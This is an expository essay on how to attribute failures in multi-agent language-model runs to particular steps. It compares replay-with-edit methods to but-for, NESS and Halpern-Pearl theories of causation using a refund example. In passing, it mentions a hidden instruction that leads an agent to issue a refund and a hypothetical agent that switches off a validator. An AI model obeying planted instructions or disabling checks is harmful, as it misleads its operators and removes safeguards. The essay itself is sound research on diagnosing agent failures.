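|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Plan | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Execution | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Check | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Shah's method measures the first column of percentages. The search makes no difference, but it appears to matter as much as the plan because redoing the search also gives the agent a new plan. Shah's point-of-commitment rule selects the last step with a clear effect, which here is the check.

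The rule works well when one decision determines the outcome. In Shah's example of the hidden instruction, once the agent has decided to refund, it calls the refund tool almost automatically. Redoing the call changes little, so the rule selects the decision instead. Shah also tested the rule on an artificial three-step model in which only the middle step mattered, and the rule selected that step.

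It is harder to accept that being the last step that could have saved the run makes a step the cause of the failure. In the table, the wrong plan had already cut the chance of success from 60% to 20% before the check took place. The missed check eliminated the remaining chance. If the team added a second check that also missed the error, the point of commitment would move to that check, even though the plan and the first check had not changed. The rule identifies the last opportunity to save the run, which depends on how many opportunities the designers provided.

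The last column of the table subtracts a placebo from each step's result, namely the success rate when the agent keeps the original step and redoes only what follows. This removes the false effect of the search and divides the lost chances between the plan and the check. A rough version of the same calculation is possible for the run with the faulty email. When the agent kept the original step 42 and wrote a new email, it succeeded in three of five replays. When it also kept the original email at step 43, it succeeded in one of five. That would put the email's own effect at about 40 percentage points, though five replays are far too few to trust the figure.

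Going back further doesn't always help. Replaying the original action at step 34 of that run led to no successes in five attempts. The agent had to issue the later refunds again, and perhaps it got some of them wrong the second time.

The point of commitment also depends on how many replays the researcher does. Suppose redoing a late step saves the run 5% of the time. In ten replays it will probably never do so, and the rule will select an earlier step. With several hundred replays of the same run, the small effect becomes clear and the rule selects the late step instead.

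More seriously, the method only finds steps where the agent sometimes acts differently. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, letting it decide again has no effect. The failures in Canale and Soulis's benchmark were close to this from the first irreversible step onwards, with second tries succeeding 3.5% of the time. Shah's method would find little there, yet single edits raised the success rate by up to half. An action the agent always takes can still cause a failure, just as a bridge can collapse because of a design its engineer would have drawn the same way every time.

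*Before the Fall* makes the same kind of measurement more cautiously. It compares the chance of failure from a point in the run with the chance of failure from the beginning, using small models on calendar, refund, file and inventory tasks. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point after which failure became distinctly more likely. In five, the agent was likely to fail from the start, so no step marked a turn for the worse. The other seven were too unstable under replay to classify. Naming one step as the cause would therefore have been unsupported in 12 of the 25 runs. The paper concludes that replay methods should report this uncertainty and not assign every failure a root cause at some step.

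### Who carries on after the edit

The agent that finishes the run affects the result as much as the edit does. *Repairs for Whom?* calls this agent the *executor*, a term that covers the model, its prompt, its sampling settings and how the software handles invalid actions. A strong executor may succeed from a state where a weak one fails, whether both get the same edit or none.

In one example, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fails a household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The best edit for this model is going to the fridge at the first step. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the best edit is the same action at step 20. The larger model already succeeds from the first step without help, so an edit there would not improve its result.

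To measure the effect of such differences, *Repairs for Whom?* kept the failed runs and candidate edits fixed and varied only the executor used to choose among the edits. The small agent then carried out the chosen edit. In ALFWorld, the average net gain was 82 points when the choice was based on five replays per edit by the small agent itself, but 57 when it was based on five by the larger model, a loss of 25 points. More replays by the larger model helped slowly, with 20 of them about as useful as one by the small agent. In WebShop, a simulated online store scored from 0 to 1, the loss was 0.07, but choosing well added only 0.16 there.

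Noise doesn't explain all of this. In 37 of the failed ALFWorld runs, the two models had different best edits. In fresh replays, the small model did 33 points better on average with its own best edit than with the larger model's, and the larger model did 18 points better with its own. In eight of those runs, the two models' results were clear and opposite. The 37 runs were picked because the models disagreed, so they show that real reversals occur but not how often.

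If the agent always chooses its most likely next word, replays become nearly repeatable, which could reduce both the effect of luck and the need for repeated runs. But the deployed agent doesn't choose words this way, so an edit that works in these replays may not work for it. Choosing edits from such replays lowered performance in ALFWorld by 8 to 13 points, apparently in part because an agent without randomness tends to get stuck repeating its own mistakes.

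The best step to edit also depends on the executor, the model that replays the run. *Repairs for Whom?* looked for the best of three edit positions in each of 30 failed ALFWorld runs. The larger model's replays gave the same position as the small agent's in 32% of runs, about what guessing would achieve. Two separate halves of the small agent's own replays agreed in 62%, so the location was uncertain even with the right executor. In a simple grid world, where stepping on a trap determines the point of no return, agreement between the models was 72%, about the same as the agent's agreement with itself.

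Some knowledge does carry over between models. When *Repairs for Whom?* fixed the position in advance and asked only for the best action there, other models chose the same action as the small agent in 86% to 90% of cases in ALFWorld. Usually one action was good for every model. The models disagreed mainly about where help was needed, which is a problem for a test meant to identify the step that caused the failure.

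Even an updated version of the same agent counts as a different executor. After one round of training on repairs, new versions of the small model chose edits for the old version that were 55 to 60 points worse than the ones the old version chose for itself. The new versions also no longer needed a repair at 73% to 82% of the positions where the old version had. So improving an agent can make a step stop being fixable, in the sense of having an edit with a positive net gain, but it can't change what caused an earlier failure. An investigator could avoid this problem by replaying the run with the exact version that failed, but that version may no longer be available. Canale and Soulis note that they could pin the open-weight models in their study, while the models they reached through a company's servers change over time.

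## What it takes for a step to be an actual cause

*Actual causation* concerns what brought about one particular outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example that 30 years of heavy smoking caused the cancer David got last year. The general claim that smoking causes cancer doesn't settle what caused any one person's illness. What caused a shop to pay out €400 in one particular run is also a question of actual causation.

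The usual starting point is the *but-for test*, by which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for the event. David Hume gave an early version in 1748, writing of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Hume offered this as a restatement of a quite different idea, that causes are events regularly followed by similar effects, and he never developed the but-for version.

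In 1973, David Lewis analyzed causation by asking what would have happened without an event. To answer this, he considered the possible world most like ours in which the event is missing. Normally, that world shares our past until just before the event, when a small departure from our laws prevents it. The usual laws then apply again. Replay with an edit works in much the same way. Lewis counted an event as a cause if a chain of events leads from it to the effect, each depending on the one before. Where chance plays a part, he asked whether the effect would have been much less likely without the event, which is close to asking whether the net gain is large.

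Under the but-for test, which lawyers call *sine qua non*, a court asks whether the victim would have suffered the same harm without the defendant's action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English-speaking courts, for both crimes and civil wrongs.

### A stated alternative or any alternative

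Answering that question requires deciding what takes the place of the missing action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant who negligently destroys a ship's life preserver, after which a sailor drowns for lack of one. If the preserver had been hanging intact on the deck, somebody might have thrown it in time, but if heavy seas had destroyed it instead, the sailor would have drowned anyway.

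This is where the but-for test differs from the test for a fixable step. Write x for what the step actually contained:

- The step is a but-for cause, compared with a stated alternative x*, if the run failed with x and would have succeeded with x*.
- The step is fixable if the run failed with x and would succeed with at least one x′ among all the edits that the researcher allows.

The but-for test fixes one alternative, x*, in advance and then checks whether the failure would still have occurred. In a search for fixable steps, the researcher tries many alternatives and keeps any that succeeds. A but-for cause is therefore always fixable, provided x* is among the allowed edits, but a fixable step need not be a but-for cause. Suppose a fifth agent had opened the refund run by writing "Hello" to the team, and the proposer copies any amount a colleague mentions. Changing the greeting to "Hello,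 the refund is €40" makes the run succeed, so the greeting is a fixable step. But the amount would still have been €400 if the agent had said nothing or written "Good morning".

The formal version of the but-for test is closer to fixability. Halpern calls an event a but-for cause if *some* other value of its variable would have prevented the outcome. The result therefore depends on which values the model allows each variable to take. If the greeting's only values are "says hello" and "stays silent", it is not a but-for cause. If the values include every message anyone could write, the two tests coincide, apart from the complications of chance.

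Some philosophers include the alternative in the causal claim itself. On Jonathan Schaffer's account, causation relates four things, as in "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed caused her illness, but stealing it rather than buying it did not.

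The same is true of the sender's payment in the refund run. Paying €400 rather than €40 caused the failure, but paying €400 by card rather than by bank transfer did not. Paying at once rather than asking the approvers to confirm did not cause it either, because they would have approved the order again. Whether D is a but-for cause thus depends on which options one thinks the sender had. Courts sometimes narrow the options by changing only the feature of an act that made it negligent. For the proposer, that would mean correcting only the sum, but the sender's payment had no negligent feature to change.

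### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Under the but-for test, neither approval is a cause of the loss, which seems wrong, or at least odd. Lewis's chains don't change this result, because the payment depends on neither approval and so no chain can start from either.

In 1959, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré laid the groundwork for another test. Richard Wright, a law professor, developed it in the 1980s under the name *NESS*, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It takes three steps:

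1. Confirm that the candidate actually happened.
2. Find a set of conditions that actually held, with the candidate among them, and that together were sufficient for the outcome.
3. Remove the candidate. If the rest of the set is no longer sufficient, the candidate is a cause.

The first approval caused the payment because it was sufficient under the shop's rule to release the payment, and removing it leaves nothing in the set. The payment caused the failure because the payment and the €400 order were together sufficient for the wrong amount to leave the account, while the order alone was not. These links form a chain from the first approval to the failure. The same reasoning works for the second approval. The set need not contain everything that happened, so each approval can be tested with the other left out.

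Wright requires *causal* sufficiency, which follows causal laws from conditions to their consequences and never backwards. A bank statement that correctly shows a €400 payment lets anyone deduce that the payment took place, but it did not cause the payment. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, expresses causal sufficiency with structural equations by reading each equation as a bundle of causal laws. The equation D = B or C contains two laws: the sender pays if the first approver approves, and the sender pays if the second approver approves.

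Wright presented the NESS test as an alternative to counterfactual theories, since it doesn't ask whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Beckers finds less conflict between the two. He proves that every but-for cause also passes the NESS test, so the test only adds to the but-for causes.

### Holding part of the run still

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for question but changed the circumstances in which it is asked. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this helps. A bank checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank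 would still have rejected her without checking it. So neither her sex nor her credit is a cause under the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl's approach lets us hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check and change only her sex. A man who had not failed a check would have got the loan, so her sex was a cause and her credit was not.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, an article whose journal version came out in 2005, turn this idea into a definition. Relative to a model, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

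- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2.** One can divide the variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find a different value x′ for X and values w′ for W, such that:
  - (a) setting X to x′ and W to w′ prevents the outcome;
  - (b) with X at its actual value x, the outcome still happens, even if one sets only some of the variables in W to w′ and holds any of those in Z at their actual values.
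- **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

Informally, Z contains the process through which the candidate works, and W contains the surroundings. Part (a) is a but-for test in altered surroundings. Part (b) guards against alterations that interfere with the process under test. Without it, too many irrelevant events would count as causes. AC3 keeps unnecessary parts out of a cause. For example, if dropping a lit match caused a forest fire, dropping the match and sneezing should not also count as a cause. The variables in W, the values they take during the test and the new value x′ together form the *witness* that the candidate is a cause.

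To test whether the first approval is a cause, we put the second approval in W and set it to a refusal. If the first approver refuses too, no money leaves the account, which satisfies (a). If the first approver approves, the €400 goes out whatever the second approver does, which satisfies (b). So the first approval is a cause, and by symmetry so is the second.

This definition can produce false causes because it allows a witness in which people do things they never did. Halpern discusses Brad Weslake's example of a lamp with three switches. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1, and the lamp is on if at least two switches match. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The first switch seems to have nothing to do with the light, since it matches neither of the others. But if the second switch were at 1, the lamp would be on with the first switch at 1 and off with it at 0, so the 2005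 definition counts the first switch's position as a cause.

Halpern therefore changed AC2 in 2015. One may still hold variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had:

- **AC2, 2015 version.** There is a set of variables W and a different value x′ for X such that, with W held at its actual values, setting X to x′ prevents the outcome.

Part (b) now follows automatically, so it is no longer needed. The first switch is no longer a cause, because no witness may change the second switch's position. Alice's sex is still a cause, because she did not in fact fail a credit check.

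Neither approval, however, is a cause alone. Changing the first approval to a refusal does not prevent the failure, and holding the second at its actual value only ensures that the money goes out. Changing both prevents the payment, and changing only one does not, so the two approvals together are a cause and each is *part of a cause*. Halpern remarks that parts of causes often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. He also considers it arguably an advantage that the 2015 definition can distinguish a shop where one approval is enough from one that requires both. Under the 2005 definition, each approval is a cause in either shop.

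An ordinary replay with one edit cannot carry out these tests in full because it lets every later step respond to the edit, so in effect it uses an empty witness. To test a nonempty witness under the 2015 definition, one would edit a step and force some later steps to repeat their recorded text. The 2005 definition may also require someone to write steps that never took place. Checking every witness is a further obstacle, since for the first step of a 66-step run, one could force or free each of the 65 later steps, which gives 2⁶⁵, or about 37 billion billion, possible witnesses. Urbaniak and colleagues describe exact checking as intractable beyond toy examples and propose sampling witnesses instead. Their method may miss a rare witness, and it requires a causal model that can generate the counterfactual outcomes.

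### The four steps compared

The table applies each test to the original refund run.

| Step | But-for test | NESS test | Halpern and Pearl, 2005 version | Halpern, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the proposer writes €400 | Cause, compared with writing €40 | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| B: the first approver approves | Not a cause, compared with refusing | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause, together with C |
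| C: the second approver approves | Not a cause, compared with refusing | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause, together with B |
| D: the sender pays €400 | Cause, compared with paying €40; not a cause, compared with paying €400 by another method | Cause, if the sender could depart from a released order | Cause, if the sender could depart from a released order | Cause, if the sender could depart from a released order |

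The condition in the last row comes from the list of values. In the simple model, D = 0 covers both paying €40 and paying nothing, and either would have prevented the failure. Someone who thinks that a sender with one job never had those options once an order was released could replace D with two variables. One records whether the shop's rule released the order, and the other records whether the sender paid a released order by card or by bank transfer. In this model, the sender's step is not a cause under any of the tests, because the payment method doesn't change the amount.

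All the tests count the proposer's order as a cause because it is a but-for cause. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all versions of his and Pearl's definition, and Beckers proves the same for the NESS test. So in a run without randomness, if editing a step prevents the failure, the step was a cause in all these senses, provided it could reasonably have taken the edited value. An edit that fails to prevent the failure shows much less, since the approvals are causes or parts of causes even though no single approver could have prevented the failure by refusing.

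Like the but-for test, the theories also count too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, though few people would call it a cause. Similarly, the refund failure depended on the customer asking for a refund. One common response is to give more weight to abnormal events than to normal ones, but the tests in the table don't include this.

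### Dependence and production

Ned Hall argued in "Two Concepts of Causation" (2004) that people use the word "cause" for two relations. One is *dependence*, where the outcome would not have happened without the event. The other is *production*, where the event helps bring about the outcome, as a thrown rock breaks a bottle. Unlike dependence, production requires a continuous process connecting cause to effect, and it always passes along a chain, so if A produces B and B produces C, then A produces C.

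The proposer's order produced the failure, and the failure also depended on it. The sum of €400 passed from the order to the payment, and without the order the right amount would have gone out. But a failure can depend on a step that did not produce it. If a defendant stops a lifeguard from rescuing a swimmer, who then drowns, the death depends on what the defendant did, but the water caused the drowning and no process runs from the defendant to the swimmer. Similarly, if one agent in a team switches off a validator that would have blocked the €400 order, the failure depends on that step, although the step contributed nothing to the order or the payment.

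The approvals may show the reverse, depending on how the shop releases money. If an approval is a message that prompts the sender to pay, each approval helped to produce the payment, even though the payment depended on neither. Suppose instead that orders go out automatically unless both approvers block them, and neither does. "Approving" is then just not blocking. The equation is still D = B or C, so the formal tests give the same results. But the payment does not depend on either approver's inaction, and on Hall's view an absence produces nothing.

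Courts seem to treat acts and omissions differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two culpable people each do something sufficient for a harm, both are always liable. But when two people each fail to prevent a harm and either failure would have been enough, courts mostly find neither liable, even if both had a duty to act. A structural equation does not record whether an approval was an act or an omission, so a model that is adequate for the tests in the table may still lack information a court would want.

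### Can one definition fit every case?

Halpern writes that he knows of no way to argue convincingly that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. Researchers have tested definitions against small stories and revised them when a verdict seemed wrong. A story about a prisoner led to the change from the 2001 definition to the 2005 one. The prisoner dies if one guard loads a gun and a second guard fires it, or if a third guard fires his own gun. The first guard loads, the second does not fire, and the third does. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the death, a result the later definitions avoid.

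Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, revives the problem by changing the example slightly, so that the third guard fires only if the second does not pull the trigger. If the first guard had not loaded the second guard's gun *and* the second guard had pulled the trigger, the gun would have been empty, the third guard would not have fired, and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him. The 2015 definition therefore counts loading the gun as part of a cause of the death, although nobody fired it. Beckers thinks this is plainly a mistake, and that seems right.

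Beckers argues in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) that testing definitions against intuitions about examples cannot produce agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. He starts instead from the idea behind the NESS test, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Six ways of defining sufficiency and two ways of defining necessity give him twelve definitions of causation. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, which gives that definition a better justification than a list of examples could. But to choose among the twelve, Beckers goes back to intuitions about examples, mostly Halpern and Pearl's own, and prefers a different definition because it handles them better.

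The plain NESS test also gives an implausible result in one case. One assassin holds fire, so a second assassin's bullet reaches the victim. Holding fire ensured that the first assassin's bullet did not hit, which helped the second bullet to hit and kill the victim. By the chain rule, holding fire caused the death. To avoid this, Beckers proposes the *Counterfactual NESS* definition. A candidate cause must pass the NESS test along some path of variables, and there must be an alternative to it that would *not* cause the same outcome along that path or any part of it. Shooting would have killed the victim along part of the same path, so holding fire no longer counts as a cause. In the refund example, the first approver's approval passes the plain test, and it also passes the new one because a refusal would have played no part in the payment.

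*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the cycle of proposals and counterexamples as ongoing, and notes that some authors now favour several notions of actual causation over a search for the one true definition. The disagreement may matter less than it seems to someone investigating a failed run, because the account of the failure should include both approvals whether each is a cause or only part of one. It matters much more whether the investigator uses one of these theories or the but-for test, because the but-for test leaves both approvals out.

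### Who chooses the variables

A harder objection is that all these verdicts depend on the model. Halpern shows that adding variables can change the verdicts for a forest fire with two sufficient causes, and the same is true of the refund. Suppose the software records whether an order went out on the first approval only, on the second only, or on both. In the actual run it went out on both. If we change the first approval to a refusal and hold "second only" at its actual value, "no", then all three values are "no" and the sender does not pay. Under the 2015 definition, each approval is now a cause on its own.

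Suppose instead that the software records only whether the second approval released an order without the first. The sender then pays if the first approver approves or if this new variable is 1. By the same method, the first approval is still a cause, but the second is no longer even part of a cause, although the approvers did exactly the same things in each version.

Halpern thinks this is desirable. If a model has variables for how the order came to be released, presumably somebody cares how that happened, and the verdict should reflect it. Halpern and Pearl reply similarly to the general objection that verdicts depend on the model. They argue that the dispute should be about which model better represents the aspects of the world that matter, which is what people argue about in court.

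The reply is convincing when people have chosen the variables for a reason. With AI agents, whoever designed the log may have made that choice. If a database has room for only one approver's name, an analysis based on it could clear the second approver just because there was no field for their name. An analyst could guard against this by trying several reasonable models and reporting any verdict that changes between them.

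Verdicts can change when the variables stay the same but the values they can take differ. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017), Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, Jane is not a cause of Bob's death under either the NESS test or the 2015 definition, because Julie's dose alone accounts for the death. If the least Julie could have given was half a dose, Jane is a cause under the NESS test and part of a cause under the 2015 definition. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on options Julie never took, and would count Jane as a contributor either way.

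Halpern and Pearl made much the same complaint about a stricter notion they called strong causation. Suppose two arsonists each light a match that would burn down the forest. Each match is a strong cause of the fire. But if the arsonists also have the option of calling the fire department, neither match is a strong cause on its own, even though nobody calls. Halpern and Pearl found it strange that an unused option could make this difference. The 2015 definition has a similar weakness. This is awkward for work on agents, because a step written by a language model can contain almost any text, and the run itself doesn't list the alternatives.

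## When several faults each suffice: a cause that no single fix reveals

Halpern considers a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which would have been enough to burn the forest down. If one had been absent, the other would still have burned it down, so neither is a but-for cause. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that nothing caused the fire. Philosophers call it *overdetermination* when two or more events each suffice for an outcome and all of them take effect.

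The two approvals in the refund run are like the lightning and the match, since either one is enough to release the €400 order. Editing one step at a time still identifies the proposer in that run. But if the wrong order came from outside the team and one approval were still enough, the two approvals would be the only mistakes in the run, and correcting only one of them would not change the outcome.

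*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive failure step much as Who&When does, as the earliest step whose ideal correction turns failure into success. The definition applies only if such a step exists, and none does here. Ideally, an approver would refuse, but the other approval would still release the money. The sender already acted ideally, because its job is to pay approved orders. So no agent is responsible under this definition, although two agents made mistakes and the shop lost €360.

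*CausalFlow* also replaces one step at a time, but it doesn't restrict the replacement to what the agent should have done. It might therefore find that the run succeeds if the sender pays €40. It would then attribute the failure to the sender and to neither approver, which is arguably worse than finding no cause. Yeh and colleagues argue more generally that single-step interventions cannot capture compound errors.

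Such failures may not be rare. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that two rocks could hit a window at the same moment only through a conspiracy or a great coincidence. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, replies that many cases need neither. When a large rock breaks a window, either half of the rock would have been enough, and the halves arrive together because they are parts of the same rock. Engineers also create redundancy on purpose, for example by using ten columns to hold up a roof that five could carry. Teams of agents seem closer to these cases than to the two rocks. If both approvers run on the same language model and read the same order, they may well make the same mistake for the same reason.

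### Sets that suffice and sets that repair

How fixing a step relates to causing the failure can be worked out exactly for a simple kind of system, in which two assumptions hold:

- Correcting a fault never does harm. If the run succeeds with some of its faults corrected, it also succeeds with more of them corrected.
- The only edit allowed is to correct a fault.

Suppose also that chance plays no part, and that the run succeeds once all its faults are corrected. A set of the run's faults is *sufficient* if the run fails with those faults in place and all the others corrected. A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller set within it is sufficient.

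The original refund run has three faults, A, B and C, and it fails if A is present with B or C. If only A and B remain, the €400 goes out on the first approval, and if only A and C remain, it goes out on the second. If only B and C remain, the order is for the right amount, so approving it does no harm. If only A remains, both approvers refuse the order. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {A, B} and {A, C}. All three faults together are also sufficient, but not minimal.

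Two rules now connect these sets to the tests:

1. Correcting a fault on its own rescues the run if and only if the fault belongs to *every* minimal sufficient set.
2. A fault passes the NESS test if and only if it belongs to *at least one* minimal sufficient set.

To prove the first rule, suppose some minimal sufficient set lacks the fault. Correcting the fault leaves that set in place, and any other remaining faults cannot prevent the failure, so the run still fails. Now suppose correcting the fault does not rescue the run. The remaining faults must then be sufficient. We can remove them one at a time, keeping the rest sufficient, until no more can be removed. This leaves a minimal sufficient set without the fault.

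The proof of the second rule is similar. The NESS test requires a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when the fault is removed. Any minimal sufficient set containing the fault meets this requirement. Conversely, if a set is sufficient only with the fault, it can be trimmed to a minimal sufficient set. The trimmed set must still contain the fault, since otherwise the original set would have been sufficient without it.

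So in these systems, every fault whose correction alone rescues the run is a cause, because it belongs to every minimal sufficient set and a failed run has at least one. But a fault can be a cause even if correcting it alone doesn't rescue the run. A belongs to both sets, so correcting it rescues the run. B and C each belong to only one, so they are causes that no single correction reveals. Single-step testing finds all the causes only when there is exactly one minimal sufficient set, and it finds none when the sets have no fault in common. The latter happened when the wrong order came from outside the team, where the minimal sufficient sets of the agents' faults are {B} and {C}.

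A *minimal repair set* is a set of steps that restores success when all of them are corrected, but not when only some are. To restore success, a repair has to correct at least one fault in every minimal sufficient set. Correcting A is enough because A belongs to both {A, B} and {A, C}, while a repair that leaves A alone has to correct both B and C. The minimal repair sets are therefore {A} and {B, C}, which are also the causes among the three faults under Halpern's 2015 definition.

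Every fault in the refund run appears in some minimal sufficient set and also in some minimal repair set. Bertossi and Salimi (2015), in *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back*, prove the corresponding result for databases that break their own rules. They count a record as a cause if deleting it removes the violation, either on its own or after certain other records have been deleted. A record is a cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of records that produces a violation, and exactly when some minimal repair deletes it. In one of their examples, which has the same structure as the refund run, two rules forbid a record from appearing alongside either of two others, and the database contains all three. Deleting either the first record or both of the others repairs the database.

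The assumption that corrections never do harm is easy to violate. Suppose a refund of €40 passes through three agents. Two of them wrongly multiply the amount by ten, the third wrongly divides it by ten, and the customer gets €400. Each error alone would produce a wrong amount, so there are three minimal sufficient sets with one error each, and the first rule implies that no single correction will work. Yet correcting either multiplication does work, because the two remaining errors cancel out. If an engineer stopped there, the replay would succeed but two faults would remain in the system. Correcting the division alone would raise the payment to €4,000.

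### Broken gates

The idea that a repair must break up every sufficient set comes from the much older problem of diagnosing a faulty device. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, asks which components could be broken when a device's readings do not match its design. He calls a set of components a *conflict set* if, given the readings, they cannot all be working. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components whose being faulty, while the rest work, is consistent with the readings. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal *hitting sets* of the conflict sets, meaning the sets that include at least one component from each conflict set and would no longer do so if any component were removed.

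His main example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but both outputs are wrong. The wrong sum shows that gates X1 and X2 cannot both be working, and the wrong carry shows that X1, A2 and O1 cannot all be working. A fault in X1 alone would explain both errors, because X1 belongs to both conflict sets. If X1 is working, X2 must be faulty along with either A2 or O1. So there are three diagnoses: {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

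The same mathematics applies to the refund if we replace conflict sets with minimal sufficient sets, and diagnoses with minimal repair sets. Reiter shows that a single component is a diagnosis if and only if it belongs to every conflict set, which is the counterpart of the first rule. But the circuit's three diagnoses are rival guesses about which gates are broken, whereas in the refund run we already know that A, B and C are all faults, and {A} and {B, C} are two ways to repair the run.

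This affects how much weight to give a single fix. Reiter says that people usually prefer a diagnosis with one faulty component because they expect components to fail independently, which makes two failures at once less likely. That preference is sensible when guessing which gate is broken, but it gives no reason to prefer {A} over {B, C} as an account of what went wrong with the refund, where all three failures certainly happened. The repair {A} changes only one component, but it leaves in place two approvers that will pass the next wrong order. If the approvers share a model, it is also doubtful that they fail independently.

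### Why "and" turns into "or"

The words for these cases are confusing because "either" and "both" swap between breaking a run and repairing it. If *either* of two faults is enough to break a run, repairing it requires correcting *both*. If the run breaks only when *both* faults are present, correcting *either* one repairs it. The table shows how changing the shop's approval rule changes the two kinds of set.

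| Shop's rule | The run fails if the order is wrong and | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal repair sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval releases the order | B or C is present | {A, B} and {A, C} | {A} and {B, C} |
| Both approvals are required | B and C are present | {A, B, C} | {A}, {B} and {C} |

Under the stricter rule, each approver could have stopped the payment alone, and a single-step test finds all three faults. Under the looser rule, the test finds only the proposer's. It therefore tends to identify an approver's mistake as a cause when the others' mistakes were also needed, but not when that approver's mistake would have been enough to release the money. Most people would expect nearly the opposite from a test of responsibility.

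Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, call a repair "jointly necessary" when two messages both need correcting because each is enough to cause the failure alone. But in their introduction they describe errors that "arise only through the joint effect of multiple messages", which more naturally fits the opposite case, where correcting either message is enough. Readers of this literature should check whether "joint" refers to the faults or to the repairs.

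### Replaying steps in pairs

Li and colleagues aim to recover all the minimal repair sets of a failed run up to a chosen size, which they call the *minimal repair family*. A list of suspicious steps with a score for each doesn't show whether two steps with equal scores are alternatives or both need correcting. If the family contains {B} and {C} as separate members, correcting either step works, whereas if it contains {B, C} as one member, correcting both works but correcting either alone does not.

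Their procedure, Graph-Constrained Joint Replay, uses a graph that records which messages each later message depended on. It searches for repair sets of one or two messages as follows:

1. Discard every message from which no path in the graph leads to the failure.
2. Replay the run with nothing corrected, to confirm that it still fails.
3. Correct each remaining message on its own, replay what follows, and keep the corrections that succeed.
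4. Correct pairs of messages, but only if the two come from different agents, neither influenced the other, and their effects meet at some later point. Skip any pair that contains a message already known to work alone, since that pair could not be minimal.

The second step is a placebo replay, so the procedure has some protection against rescues that a second try would have produced anyway.

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on 90 simulated workflows in which a first agent passes work to two others and a fourth combines the results. In 30 workflows, correcting one particular message was enough. In another 30, either of two corrections was enough, and in the last 30, two corrections were needed together. Each workflow had between 6 and 14 candidate messages, some of them irrelevant. The procedure recovered the complete family in all 90 cases. It used an average of 25.3 replays, compared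 with 56.3 for trying every message alone and every pair.

Replaying one message at a time needed only 10.7 replays on average. It was right about all the cases where one correction was enough, but scored 0 on the 30 that needed two. The 0 follows from the method's definition, since it never corrects two messages together. A more informative comparison is with a ranking that divided credit among the messages and always returned the top two. The ranking was right about the cases that needed two corrections, but when correcting either of two messages would have been enough, it listed both as needing correction.

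A smaller experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for all four roles in 24 arithmetic problems. The experimenters corrupted the number that one or both of the middle agents sent to the last agent, and a repair restored the original number. The procedure again found every family, using 10 model calls on average, compared with 21 for an exhaustive search. A language model that only read the log of the failed run got a third of the cases right and none of those that needed two corrections. The search was easy, though, because each run had only three candidate messages, one of them irrelevant, and an exact calculator gave the middle agents their results, so the only errors were the planted ones.

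The procedure has several limits that matter more outside the laboratory. Somebody has to supply the correct version of each message, which is often the hard part in a real failure. The procedure also needs a complete graph. When Li and colleagues hid a random 10% of the graph's connections, the share of families recovered fell from 100% to 55.2%. In 73.3% of cases, at least one true repair was still fully visible among the remaining messages, so an engineer who wanted just one working repair would have lost less than one who wanted the complete list.

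The rule that neither message may influence the other is also restrictive. Li and colleagues included 30 further workflows that needed two corrections, where one faulty message came before the other in the same chain. The procedure gave no answer for any of them, as its design implies. It could find {B, C} in the refund run because the approvers check the order separately and the sender receives both verdicts. If the second approver read the first one's verdict before deciding, the rule would exclude the pair. Many agent teams work in one shared conversation, and *CausalFlow* models a run as a chain in which each step depends on all the earlier ones. In such a chain, the rule excludes every pair, and the procedure reduces to replaying one step at a time.

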